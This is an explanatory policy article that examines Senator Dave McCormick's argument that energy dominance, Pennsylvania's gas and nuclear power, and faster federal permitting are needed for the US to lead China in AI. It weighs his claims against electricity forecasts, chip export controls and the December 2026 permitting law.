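# Dave McCormick's argument that energy abundance is the key to winning on AI

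## What does McCormick argue, and where has he argued it?

Dave McCormick, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania since January 2025, argues that the United States cannot beat China in artificial intelligence (AI) without much more electricity, and that Pennsylvania's gas, nuclear plants and workforce should supply it. He has argued this since his first months in office, most fully in a major address on AI at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, on July 29, 2026, which the Office of Senator Dave McCormick published as *Senator McCormick Unveils Vision for American AI Leadership* (2026). He usually calls the goal "energy dominance", the Trump administration's phrase for producing enough energy to meet American needs and export the surplus. He uses the word "abundance" less often, and only once in the address, when criticizing "utopians who promise effortless abundance".

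McCormick told City & State (2026), a state politics magazine, that he grew up in Bloomsburg, Pennsylvania, where globalization cut the main employer, a carpet company, from 3,000 workers to 100. He graduated from West Point, fought in the Gulf War and later ran a technology company in Pittsburgh. According to PBS, he held senior posts in the Commerce and Treasury departments under George W. Bush, then joined the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates and became its chief executive. His book on competition with China, *Superpower in Peril*, came out in 2023. He won his Senate seat on his second attempt. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted at his swearing-in that he had ended Bob Casey's 18 years in the chamber.

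A data center is a building full of computer servers, and a large one that trains or runs AI can use as much power as a city. Compute is the processing power available for training or running AI, and it requires chips and electricity. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. PJM operates the power grid and wholesale electricity market for Pennsylvania, all or part of a dozen other states, and Washington, D.C. A behind-the-meter power plant supplies a data center directly instead of through the public grid.

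### The argument in five steps

McCormick has made each of these points in public, most of them several times.

1. The race with China is existential. He used that word at the Manhattan Institute on July 29, 2026, and said that a Chinese victory would give Beijing military, economic and technological supremacy. In the City & State interview, also from July, he described the danger more mildly: China would set the rules for AI and for the global economy.

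2. Leadership in AI needs more compute. "To win the AI race, we must build more compute," he said in the July 29 address. He spends less time on this step than on any other.

3. Compute needs more power. "We can't win without more energy," wrote McCormick (2026), in *How Congress must and can unchain US energy*, a New York Post op-ed of April 29. On February 4 he had told a conference of INCOMPAS, a trade association for internet and telecommunications companies, that the energy would have to come from nuclear, renewable and fossil sources together, as Urbach (2026) reported in *Energy for AI Will Require An All-Source Approach, McCormick Says*.

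4. Slow permitting, the process of government approval for energy projects, holds the power back. The April op-ed has most of his figures. A power plant takes five years to permit and a transmission line nearly eight, he wrote, and $1.5 trillion of infrastructure is waiting. Between 2013 and 2024 demand for natural gas rose 49%, while pipeline capacity rose 26% and storage 2%.

5. Pennsylvania can supply the power. In the same op-ed he ranked the state third in the country for electricity production and second for both natural gas and nuclear energy. At Lehigh University in late 2025 he said a Martian picking a state as the "AI energy Mecca" would pick Pennsylvania, and he cited its gas reserves, nine gigawatts of nuclear generation, skilled workers and universities, according to LehighValleyNews.com's *Sen. Dave McCormick argues AI revolution could revitalize Pennsylvania* (2025). On May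 18, 2026 he told the Pennsylvania Press Club that the state was "uniquely positioned", a phrase in the Mon Valley Independent's *McCormick* (2026).

McCormick's legislative program depends on the fourth step, which is weaker than the numbers make it seem. Long waits for permits show that permitting is slow, but not that it is the main obstacle. McCormick himself said in the July address that demand for workers to build energy and AI infrastructure is so high that trade schools can't keep up. If welders and electricians are scarce, a project that gets its permit sooner will still have to wait for a crew.

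The fifth step doesn't follow from the other four, because a gigawatt in Texas helps the US compete with China as much as a gigawatt in Pennsylvania. McCormick's argument for his own state is economic. He says data centers would bring thousands of jobs building them, hundreds running them, new tax revenue, and a reason for young people to stay. At Lehigh he predicted that people earning $52,000 a year would move into $100,000 jobs. He also asked listeners who agreed that Pennsylvania was in decline what else would reverse it: "if not this, with all the ups and downs, then what?" In City & State he put a similar question to residents who turn data centers away. He often makes the national argument about China and the regional argument about jobs in the same speech, but a listener can accept either one and reject the other.

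### From early 2025 to July 2026

McCormick's first version of the argument, the early 2025 op-ed *The Road to Energy Dominance Runs Through Pennsylvania*, treated AI mainly as a source of demand for the state's energy. He wrote that Pennsylvania was ready to power the AI revolution, export gas and lead in energy innovation. He described its 79 data centers as "hungry for power" and said a $7 billion terminal on the Delaware River would ship liquefied natural gas abroad. He mentioned China only once, when he said a battery maker in the Mon Valley would help end American dependence on the country, and he did not discuss rivalry with China over AI. He announced an energy and AI summit in Pittsburgh for that year, but asked nothing of the companies he hoped to attract.

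McCormick had earlier argued that AI would help Pennsylvania sell energy. In his Lehigh talk, late in the same year, he argued that the United States could not win without energy. He said there could be no AI revolution without an energy revolution, and that AI would be central to what his book had called an "existential battle" with China. He also said he had some worries about energy prices, white-collar jobs and the social effects of AI companions, but he wanted light regulation and, in LehighValleyNews.com's account, set no terms for developers.

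In early 2026, McCormick set out his terms for AI development. At the INCOMPAS conference, he said the country had no "choice of opting out" of AI and should opt in with the right guardrails. He was more specific in *Powering the AI Revolution From Pennsylvania*, an op-ed for the Pittsburgh Technology Council from around the same time. He wrote that unless developers pay for their own power, Pennsylvanians will see higher bills, "and that is unacceptable". He asked every developer to keep costs off the community, limit the damage to land and water, hire locally and buy American. He argued that the hyperscalers, the handful of companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft that build at the largest scale, had no excuse, because he expected big technology companies to spend as much as $700 billion on data centers and AI infrastructure that year.

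"There's got to be a covenant," McCormick said of the bargain on April 12 in CBS News' *Nationwide boom in AI data centers stirs resistance*. He also called American leadership in AI "the most important question facing our country". The report included a visit to Archbald, a borough of 7,000 people in northeastern Pennsylvania where developers have proposed half a dozen data centers. In a longer cut of the conversation, published as CBS News' *Extended interview* (2026), he talked about energy and AI going hand in hand, the rivalry with China, and nuclear power.

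At this stage McCormick still tended to explain opposition as a misunderstanding. After a meeting on May 7 with officials from Homer City, the site of a planned gas plant and data center, he compared the protests to the campaign against fracking 15 years earlier. He told Benavides-Colón (2026), in *McCormick defends Homer City data center project amid environmental concerns*, that most of what people had said about fracking's environmental impact "turned out not to be true". In City & State he went further and blamed misinformation, much of it from China. As evidence, he cited the popularity of AI and data centers, which he put at 85% in China and 20% in the United States. That gap doesn't establish that misinformation is the cause, since Americans could also dislike data centers because of their electric bills or because they don't want to live next to one.

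At the Manhattan Institute, McCormick repeated the charge against Chinese and Russian outlets, but he also blamed the companies for local opposition. He said they had used shell companies to buy land, brought "lawyers instead of answers" to hearings, and kept residents in the dark about the power, water and land their projects would use. Communities were refusing, he said, because "industry has not earned their trust". He cited more than 300 local bans, a new statewide moratorium in New York on hyperscale data centers, and opposition from 74% of Pennsylvania voters to an AI data center in their own community.

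Those numbers probably explain much of the change. In July 2026 McCormick still wanted what he had wanted in early 2025, which was more power plants and data centers, with Pennsylvania leading. He opposed a moratorium and thought a comprehensive rulebook for AI was "a fool's errand". The covenant is mostly a set of promises he wants companies to make to their neighbors, and he presented it as the way to get projects built, saying that developers who keep their word "will find willing partners". But he had earlier courted the industry without conditions, and now he was telling it, in front of a friendly audience, that it had behaved badly.

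### Meta and the conflict-of-interest question

Meta, one of the companies he was addressing, named his wife, Dina Powell McCormick, president and vice chairman on January 12, 2026. Her job includes partnering with governments to build and finance AI infrastructure and working with Meta's compute teams, according to Axios' *Meta taps Dina Powell McCormick as president and vice chairman*. By May, when Fortune (2026) profiled her, Meta planned $125 billion to $145 billion in capital spending for 2026.

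*Dina Powell McCormick, wife of U.S. Sen. Dave McCormick, named Meta president* (Troy, 2026) quotes Jessica Ghilani, a communications professor at the University of Pittsburgh's Greensburg campus, as saying that having a senator's wife in such a position is "absolutely beneficial" for a company hoping to stave off regulation. The senator's office replied that he would follow all Senate ethics rules. Within days, he said he would recuse himself from Senate matters specifically involving Meta but stay active on AI in general. Ethics experts expected that separation to be hard to maintain, according to a summary of the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's reporting in Cozen O'Connor Public Strategies' *Pennsylvania Perspective for Thursday, January 15, 2026* (2026).

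The recusal is narrow. It would not cover votes on faster permits or more power, because these would help Meta's rivals as well as Meta. Powell McCormick also sat on Meta's board from April to December 2025, including during the July summit that the couple hosted together. But McCormick was promoting energy dominance before she took the executive post, and some of what he has asked for since would cost Meta money. He wants developers to pay for their own power. He also wants to keep children off social media. He proposed a ban for those under 14 when he spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in January, and for those under 16 by July.

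### A prerequisite of leadership

"Energy dominance is a prerequisite of AI leadership," McCormick told City & State. He means that a country can't lead on AI without it, but he doesn't claim that it guarantees the lead. A country with all the power it needs might still fall behind for lack of chips, researchers or good ideas.

His other proposals fit this reading. In the Manhattan Institute address, he said the race requires chips and workers as well as energy. He asked Congress to pass his Remote Access Security Act, which is meant to stop Chinese users from reaching advanced chips through cloud services. He also urged the administration to keep acting against "industrial-scale distillation" (training one AI model on another's outputs to copy its abilities). Controls like these make sense only if something besides electricity limits what China can do. At Lehigh, he said the outcome would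 depend on talent, and he called for more money for basic research and more highly skilled immigrants. Both positions put him at odds with the Trump administration, though he proposed no specific immigration policy.

McCormick's argument requires only enough power to run data centers, but he makes energy "dominance" the condition for winning on AI. Dominance also includes a surplus for export, and in April McCormick asked Congress to end the rule that makes exporters of liquefied natural gas seek federal approval case by case. Exported gas doesn't power American data centers. He wants to sell it to supply allies, which is unrelated to AI, and he pointed to recent fighting in the Strait of Hormuz as a reminder of what happens when a country relies on others for fuel.

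A national need for more power also doesn't settle whether any particular project should be built. If the country needs many new gigawatts, it can find them in many places, so one township's refusal barely changes the total, though several hundred refusals might. McCormick seems to accept both points. He told City & State that the final decision lies with the communities, and at the Manhattan Institute he treated the spread of local bans as a national problem. How many refusals the country could absorb depends on how much power it needs to stay ahead of China, and neither the April op-ed nor the July address includes a figure for that.

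## Does the country with more electricity win on AI?

The United States still has the strongest AI models, even though China uses more than twice as much electricity and added about ten times as much generating capacity in 2025. This is consistent with McCormick's argument, because he says only that the United States can't lead without enough power. Analysts disagree about how close the country is to running short.

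### How much power American data centers need

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projects in *Energy demand from AI* (2025) that American data centers will use about 240 terawatt-hours more electricity in 2030 than they did in 2024, a rise of 130%. That increase is about what 27 large reactors would produce in a year of running nonstop. In its 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA projects that data centers worldwide will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, which is close to its earlier projection. Total American electricity demand rose 2.1% in 2025, and in *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, the IEA attributes about half of the American growth it expects by 2030 to data centers.

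Other forecasts vary considerably. In *Thinking fast, building slow*, the insurer Allianz expects data centers to go from roughly 5% of American electricity demand to about 9% by 2030. *Power Is the First AI Policy* (Kennedy, 2026) cites an Energy Department estimate of 4.4% in 2023 and as much as 12% by 2028. Anthropic, which would be one of the customers, said in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. The energy analyst Amory Lovins (2025) distrusts all such numbers. He recalls that in 1999 the coal industry predicted that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020, which proved far too high.

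Even if demand turns out to be low, connecting a new data center to the grid is slow. Analysts at Rabobank, a Dutch bank, estimate that it takes 36 to 84 months, compared with 12 to 24 months for construction. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, starts its paper *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* from the premise that electricity is the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity.

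### China's lead in power

China added 543 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). Solar made up 315 gigawatts, wind 119, and coal and gas about 93. The United States added 53 gigawatts, its most since 2002 but less than China added in coal and gas alone. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) lists 27.2 gigawatts of solar and 15 of batteries for that year. After retirements, American gas capacity grew by 5.7 gigawatts and nuclear by 0.06, while coal shrank by 4.4, according to Electrek (2026).

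The ten-to-one ratio overstates China's advantage. Solar farms reach their rated capacity only in strong sun, and The Star reported that the analyst Lauri Myllyvirta wrote on X that China's new coal and gas plants will probably lead to "plummeting utilisation". Most of the power will go to uses other than AI. The IEA expected electricity use by Chinese data centers to grow by about 175 terawatt-hours between 2024 and 2030, less than the growth it expected in the United States.

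Still, Chinese AI companies seem to have little trouble getting electricity. Rui Ma, who runs the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI hubs in 2025 and found that people there considered power a "solved problem", Fortune (2025) reported.

Two former senators, the Democrat Kent Conrad and the Republican Saxby Chambliss, who both advise an advocacy group called the American Edge Project, argue that energy abundance could decide the race. In FedScoop's *Energy supply is the key to the AI race with China*, they write that America's lack of supply has already let China get ahead in adopting AI, with 83% of Chinese companies using generative AI against 65% of American ones. It's hard to believe that energy supply explains this gap, because AI still uses only a few percent of American electricity and an American company that wants a chatbot can buy one today.

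### Chips are what China lacks

In May 2025, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The United States bans sales of the most advanced American chips to China, so Chinese companies have rented them in Southeast Asian data centers, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes. China had electricity to spare, but its companies were running some of their AI work on other countries' grids because the chips were there.

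A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets this arrangement, as does McCormick's Remote Access Security Act. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a license to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is based in the United States.

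Moonshot, one of the leading Chinese labs, normally leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI has missed its November date for a new flagship model. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defenses against distillation and said the chip rule could push the launch into 2027. Neither lab's reported trouble involves electricity. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months.

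China's experience shows that power isn't sufficient, but power still matters because whichever is scarcer, chips or electricity, limits what a data center can do. China is short of chips, so another hundred gigawatts would do little for its labs. The United States has the chips, so it might run out of electricity first. China's surplus could help it later if its own chipmakers catch up or Washington loosens its export controls, because China would already have the power to run the new chips.

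Chinese labs have come close to American ones with less computing power, which is a bigger problem for McCormick's argument. Bloomberg Intelligence measured the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% by October. Efficiency explains some of this, and copying may too. Federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, that this wasn't the only explanation. If copying matters a great deal, more American compute also helps Chinese labs, and a bigger lead in gigawatts produces a smaller lead in models than McCormick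 assumes.

### Does power limit American AI?

Data center developers can afford expensive power. Rabobank estimates that power makes up 10% to 15% of the total cost of owning a data center. Developers who build their own supply to avoid waiting for a grid connection pay $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, against $90 to $95 for grid power. Paying $165 instead of $90 raises the power bill by 83%. If Rabobank's estimate refers to grid power, that adds 8% to 13% to the total cost, which a company may well prefer to leaving expensive chips idle.

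In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, Ostrovsky (2026) calculates that American AI data centers could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the trend continues, and concludes that the country can probably keep up. Ostrovsky reasons that operators who can afford the chips can afford the power, and some can get it fast. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. Data centers could also use the grid's spare capacity. Grids keep enough plants to cover the few hours of highest demand, and much of that capacity sits idle the rest of the time. If data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, by partly shutting down in those peak hours, the grid could free up 76 gigawatts. Ostrovsky concedes that if this were easy, data centers would already be doing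 it.

But even well-funded buyers can't immediately get equipment that manufacturers have already sold to someone else. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) modeled higher-than-expected data center demand and found that the grid would gain very little extra capacity before 2030, because of connection backlogs and a lack of gas turbines. Data centers can generate their own power, but the IEA found that an on-site gas plant has to be 30% to 70% larger than the demand it serves to be reliable. The IEA expects such plants to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. Rabobank counts more than 130 gigawatts of proposed on-site supply, over 80% of it gas, but the IEA's numbers suggest most of it won't be running by 2030.

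RAND, a nonprofit research institution, estimated how much of the planned supply will be usable. It found plans for 300 gigawatts of new capacity by 2030, half of it behind the meter, according to TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026). After allowing for projects that never get finished, old plants that close and sources that don't always run, it was left with about 82 gigawatts. AI alone would need roughly that much on top of what it already uses to reach Epoch's 100 gigawatts, leaving little for new factories or electric cars. However, RAND assumed that data centers never reduce their consumption at peak hours, and Ostrovsky's 76 gigawatts depend on their doing so.

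A companion analysis, RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026), asks what would free up more. The researchers collected 66 barriers from published work and experts, kept the 17 that the federal government could help to remove by 2030, and estimated the gain from each group:

| Reform | Capacity by 2030 (GW) |
|---|---|
| Faster permits | 16–54 |
| Faster, cheaper grid connections | 65–130 |
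| Better use of existing power lines | 0–7 or more |
| Backup and on-site generation | 11–106 |
| All together | 92–297 |

Permitting, the center of McCormick's program, accounts for a little over a sixth of the total at both ends of the range. RAND adds that faster permits will achieve little if the projects then get stuck in a backlog for grid connections. The ranges are wide, and the selection leaves out anything Washington can't do much about, but the ordering suggests that McCormick is pushing hardest on a secondary problem.

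Some of the disagreement may be about timing. Alec Litowitz, Nick Polson and Vadim Sokolov modeled how many tokens, the chunks of text that AI models process, the country could generate with the electricity available to AI. According to AI World's *From the chip to the grid* (2026), they found that actual use was about 125 tokens per person per day, while the available electricity could support about 44,500. So chips were the limit by a wide margin at 2024 levels, but the model projects that power will become the limit by 2028. The IEA also reports a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips require, and expects it to last at least through the end of 2027. McCormick's premise is therefore stronger as a forecast for the next few years than as a description of the last few.

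The location of the power also matters. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that America already has the electricity and that the problem is getting it to the data centers. RAND found that most of the planned grid capacity is concentrated in Texas, with little or no net growth in some other regions. The country could have a surplus overall and still have a serious shortage where companies want to build.

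### Which plants can come soonest

Rabobank says large gas turbines, the core of the plants McCormick most often promotes, take three to seven years to arrive. Lovins reported in May 2025 that manufacturers were sold out for more than six years ahead, and the IEA says orders rose another 70% that year. Developers who need power sooner can use smaller turbines, as xAI did, or fuel cells, which Rabobank says take about 90 days. American developers planned to complete only 6.3 gigawatts of gas capacity in 2026, according to the EIA.

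New reactors take even longer. The last two large ones built in the United States, at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, began construction in 2013 and entered service in 2023 and 2024. President Trump's May 2025 executive order on the nuclear industry set a goal of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030, so most of their power would arrive in the 2030s even if the goal were met. The order also called for 5 gigawatts by 2030 from upgrades that let existing reactors produce more. Upgrades are quicker because they need no new site, but 5 gigawatts is a small part of what AI companies want.

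Developers are adding more solar and battery storage than any other kind of capacity. They planned to add 43.4 gigawatts of solar and 24 gigawatts of battery storage in 2026, and Rhodium Group expects new clean plants to meet all the growth in demand through 2030 in its baseline case. But Ostrovsky notes that today's batteries run down after a few hours, so a data center that relies on solar needs another source of power for long cloudy spells. Even a solar farm that is built quickly may have to wait for a grid connection.

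### The vote on clean energy credits

Climate Power, an advocacy group, says that wind and solar can come online in under two years and that McCormick "voted to gut clean energy investments" while AI companies were looking for electricity. The description fits the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the Republican tax and spending law of 2025. The Senate passed it 51–50 on July 1, with McCormick voting for it and Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. Three Republicans voted against it, and a fourth would have defeated it. The law denies tax credits to wind and solar farms that start construction after July 4, 2026, unless they are running by the end of 2027, but keeps credits for nuclear plants and batteries into the 2030s.

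McCormick's all-source position, which he set out at the INCOMPAS conference seven months after the vote, is a partial answer. A senator can want more solar farms while opposing subsidies for them. The bill also covered income taxes, Medicaid and border security, so his vote for it is weak evidence of his view on this provision. Climate Power also overreaches when it says China invested nearly $1 trillion in low-carbon energy "to win the global AI race", since China had other reasons to invest, including running its factories and meeting its emissions targets.

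The objection on timing is harder to answer. McCormick says the country urgently needs power from every source, but he voted to make two of the quickest sources more expensive to build. Developers had until July 2026 to start work and keep the credits, so that year's record solar plans don't show that the law is harmless. The effect will show toward the end of the decade, as developers run out of qualifying projects, which is also when power is forecast to become the limit on American AI.

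## What does he want built in Pennsylvania, and which laws does he want changed?

McCormick wants companies to build gas plants and data centers side by side in Pennsylvania, along with more nuclear power. Some of the plants are already under construction. He also wants Congress to shorten the time energy projects spend in federal review and in court. On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed a permitting law that does part of what McCormick asked for, though other senators wrote it.

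### The pitch and the summit

The rankings McCormick cites for Pennsylvania's gas, nuclear and electricity output measure power that already has customers, but AI companies need new plants. Jon Gray, president of the investment firm Blackstone, gave a better reason to build them in Pennsylvania. Pipelines are expensive, he said, and a developer there can "co-locate the data centers directly next to the source of power", according to The Allegheny Front's *Pennsylvania is 'poised to lead the next era' in AI and energy*. McCormick also cites skilled workers and universities. Fontaine (2026), in *Sen. Dave McCormick wants to streamline permitting process for energy projects*, quotes him calling western Pennsylvania "an AI superpower", partly because of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

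McCormick held his Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit on July 15, 2025. Trump came with four cabinet secretaries. Larry Fink of BlackRock, Darren Woods of ExxonMobil and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were among the executives, according to Route Fifty's *'This is a competition we have to win'* (2025). Josh Shapiro, the state's Democratic governor, joined McCormick on stage and promoted Amazon's recently announced $20 billion investment. Although McCormick says the country needs every source of power, The Allegheny Front reported that speakers early in the day said little about any source except gas.

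National outlets had reported that companies would pledge about $70 billion. By 8:30 that morning, McCormick's office was promising more than $90 billion, which it later broke down as about $50 billion for energy and $40 billion for data centers. In a Senate speech on April 29, 2026, McCormick credited Trump with helping to bring in "$92 billion of new investment" (congress.wiki, 2026).

The Associated Press noted in *Trump promotes major tech, energy investments in Pa. at summit* (2025) that some of the investments weren't new. Some of the money may not reach Pennsylvania, because Google pledged its $25 billion over two years for the whole PJM grid, which extends well beyond the state. Brookfield, an investment firm, announced more than $3 billion in contracts to sell Google electricity from two dams on the Susquehanna River. The dams were already running, so the contracts alone add no power.

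The split between energy and data centers is also unclear. Google, Blackstone and the cloud computing company CoreWeave pledged $56 billion for data centers and the infrastructure around them, well above the $40 billion that McCormick's office counts for data centers. Some of that money must therefore belong to the energy total or fall outside the $90 billion. The $90 billion figure is a poor measure of what the summit achieved because it only roughly reflects what companies hoped to spend in the region.

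### The projects a year later

*One Year Later, Pennsylvania's Energy and Innovation Summit Investments Are on Track* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2026) reports that 19 of the 20 investments "announced or previewed" at the summit were on track by July 2026. It doesn't identify the remaining one, and it counts projects at very different stages as on track.

Blackstone made the largest pledge for Pennsylvania alone, $25 billion. Its data center company, QTS, has bought about 1,700 acres in Luzerne County, which is progress but a small part of the pledge. Gray also promised "a large number" of gas plants with a local utility, but McCormick's office didn't mention them in its update. Gray gave no timetable at the summit, so it's hard to say whether Blackstone has fallen behind.

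Homer City is much further along. The developers broke ground early in 2026 on the site of a former coal plant in Indiana County, and by May the $10 billion project employed more than 1,000 people, Benavides-Colón reported. They expect to employ 3,600 before construction ends in 2029. But the conversion was already under way at the time of the summit, so McCormick can't credit the summit with starting it.

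Developers plan to spend more than $3.2 billion to replace another former coal plant, Bruce Mansfield in Shippingport, on the Ohio River, with a 2.5-gigawatt gas plant. They want to build up to three large data centers beside it. McCormick said on a tour in May that the plant would produce more power than the data centers needed, but Fontaine's report includes no figure for the surplus.

A mile away, the energy company Vistra is upgrading the two reactors at its Beaver Valley nuclear plant to produce 70 megawatts more each. Meta, where McCormick's wife is president, is paying for the upgrades. He called the Shippingport projects "incredible examples of what we need to be doing across America". His recusal doesn't rule out a visit like this, but he can hardly promote Pennsylvania's energy boom without promoting some of Meta's investments. He said the gas and nuclear plants would together generate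 about 1% of the energy the country uses. That is roughly right for electricity if both plants run nonstop, but their share of all energy would be smaller, because Americans also burn a great deal of fuel in cars, furnaces and factories.

Westinghouse, the reactor maker based near Pittsburgh, committed at the summit to building ten large reactors. It has since signed an agreement with the federal government worth up to $80 billion and received $17.5 billion in loans. McCormick's office counts this as a success for the summit but doesn't say where any of the reactors will be built. Pennsylvanians may get engineering and factory jobs from reactors in other states, but they won't get the electricity unless Westinghouse builds some nearby. The $80 billion also exceeds the summit's energy total, so that total can't include the reactors' full cost.

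The Trump administration and the energy company NextEra have since announced South Mon, a gas project of more than four gigawatts. Together, South Mon, Homer City and Shippingport would add about 11 gigawatts of new gas power, more than all the state's nuclear plants produce today. A data center complex outside Carlisle, which organizers previewed at the summit without formally announcing it, is under construction and could grow to nearly 1.8 gigawatts.

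### How much of Homer City's power will reach the grid?

McCormick describes Homer City as a model for his covenant because its developers will "bring more energy than they consume". The gas plant will have a capacity of 4.4 gigawatts. Corey Hessen, the project's chief executive, estimated in May that about one gigawatt, or 23% of the total, would go to the grid, enough for around 700,000 homes. In July McCormick's office put the figure at up to 800 megawatts, or 18%.

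The coal plant, which closed in 2023, had a capacity of about 1.9 gigawatts, all of it for the grid. The new plant will be more than twice as big but will supply the public with only 800 megawatts, about half what the old one could. The coal plant ran far below capacity in its last years, though, and the site now supplies nothing, so 800 megawatts would still be a gain.

The grid may not be able to depend on this extra power. If the data centers use everything that doesn't go to the grid, they will take 3.4 to 3.6 gigawatts. The plant will be only 22% to 29% larger than that, short of the 30% to 70% margin that the IEA considers necessary for reliability. So the data centers may need the power that Hessen and McCormick promise to the public as a reserve for when a turbine breaks down. The data centers could draw on the grid instead, but then the grid would lose its extra supply just as its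 demand went up.

Homer City also moved quickly, given McCormick's claim that a power plant takes five years to permit in the United States. Residents objected at public hearings in September 2025, and construction began within months. In May the developers were still waiting for a permit for a 5.8-mile gas pipeline, but that was the state's decision. The projects that McCormick says the federal system has killed are long pipelines. In his April op-ed, he blamed New York for stopping two of them by refusing them a water-quality permit. They would have carried Pennsylvania gas to the Northeast. In the Senate he added PennEast, a pipeline to New Jersey, and said more than 12,000 jobs were lost when it failed.

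### The Unlock American Energy and Jobs Act

McCormick introduced his own permitting bill, the Unlock American Energy and Jobs Act, on April 30, 2026. The bill had no co-sponsors then or a week later, according to Fontaine. His office describes the bill's four parts in *Senator McCormick Introduces Legislation to Address Federal Permitting Chokepoints* (2026).

**State water reviews.** Under the Clean Water Act, a project that needs a federal permit and might discharge into a state's waters also needs the state to certify that it will meet water-quality rules. New York used this power against the pipelines. The act already limits a review to one year, but some states have gotten around the limit by having developers withdraw and resubmit their applications. McCormick's bill would set a firm one-year deadline, make states explain a refusal in writing and limit their reviews to water quality.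 The change could help a gas plant that needs a new pipeline, but the pipelines he regrets losing would have carried gas away from Pennsylvania, where he wants the data centers.

The bill would end case-by-case federal approval of liquefied natural gas exports and stop regulators from using environmental reviews to question whether exports serve the national interest. This could make gas harder for American power plants to get, including those that supply data centers, because foreign buyers would compete for it.

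The bill would extend a new reactor's first license from 40 years to 60 and keep site pre-approvals from expiring arbitrarily. A longer license might make a reactor easier to finance, because investors would have more guaranteed years to earn their money back. But McCormick's office notes that most American reactors already run past 40 years, and a longer license doesn't speed up construction.

**Environmental lawsuits.** The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Opponents can sue if they think the study was inadequate, and a judge may cancel the approval until the agency redoes the study. McCormick would set deadlines for these cases and let only people who took part in the original review sue. Judges could no longer cancel an approval, so a developer could keep building while the case went on. Of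 his proposals, these limits are the most likely to speed up power for AI, because they could help any energy project that needs federal approval, including wind farms and power lines. They would do less for a gas plant on private land, which often doesn't need a NEPA review.

The bill's endorsements also suggest that it is mainly a bill for the gas industry, though it would help AI too. Of the 12 that McCormick's office published, seven came from gas and oil companies or their trade groups, three from building unions, one from the National Association of Manufacturers and one from Constellation, which runs nuclear plants. None came from a technology company. Gas companies do expect to fuel data centers, and Chad Zamarin, the chief executive of the pipeline company Williams, mentioned "the global race for AI". But the bill has no part devoted to the backlog of grid connections, where RAND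 found the most capacity to gain by 2030, or to deciding where interstate power lines should go.

### What the $1.5 trillion counts

McCormick's best-known number, the $1.5 trillion of infrastructure "frozen in permitting limbo", comes from the consulting firm McKinsey, which estimated a range. *Permitting Reform Would Unlock Faster Building, Stronger Growth and Lower Costs*, from Business Roundtable, a lobbying group of chief executives, gives that range as $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion of capital "tied up in review". McCormick also puts the lost economic activity at $2.4 trillion and says the projects could power more than 50 million homes. The same group's *Bipartisan Permitting Reform Would Help America Build Faster* gives ranges of $1.7 trillion to $2.4 trillion and 38 million to 54 million homes. All three of McCormick's figures are at or near the top of their ranges.

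The $1.5 trillion is the value of projects going through federal review, including infrastructure other than energy. Some of that review would happen under any system. McCormick's office says more than 650 projects are on the federal Permitting Dashboard, a public website where agencies post their timetables. Business Roundtable calls these projects "stalled", but a project on the dashboard can be on schedule.

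The large projects also dominate the averages. In *Unlocking US federal permitting*, McKinsey weighted its results by project size because expensive projects take far longer to permit than small ones. Its finding that review takes four to five years is therefore an average across dollars of planned investment, and the typical project finishes review sooner. This weighting makes sense for measuring how much investment is waiting, but it doesn't show how much of the money companies would spend if the wait were shorter, since some projects would still lack customers, workers or turbines.

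### The permitting law of December 2026

McCormick wrote in April that Congress had six months to overhaul permitting, and it took seven. Two Republicans, Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee, and two Democrats, Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse, introduced the law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, on September 30. The Senate passed it 62–33 on November 19, two weeks after midterm elections in which Republicans lost Congress. McCormick voted for it, along with 46 other Republicans, 14 Democrats and one independent, according to Bommarito Consulting's *BAAJA Passes the Senate, 62–33* (2026).

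The House passed the permitting bill 249–176 on December 1, and Trump signed it two days later. Portuondo's *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (2026) reports that the administration expects the law to lead to $1.5 trillion in new energy investment. This is probably McKinsey's figure again, but McKinsey counted projects already under review, including some outside energy.

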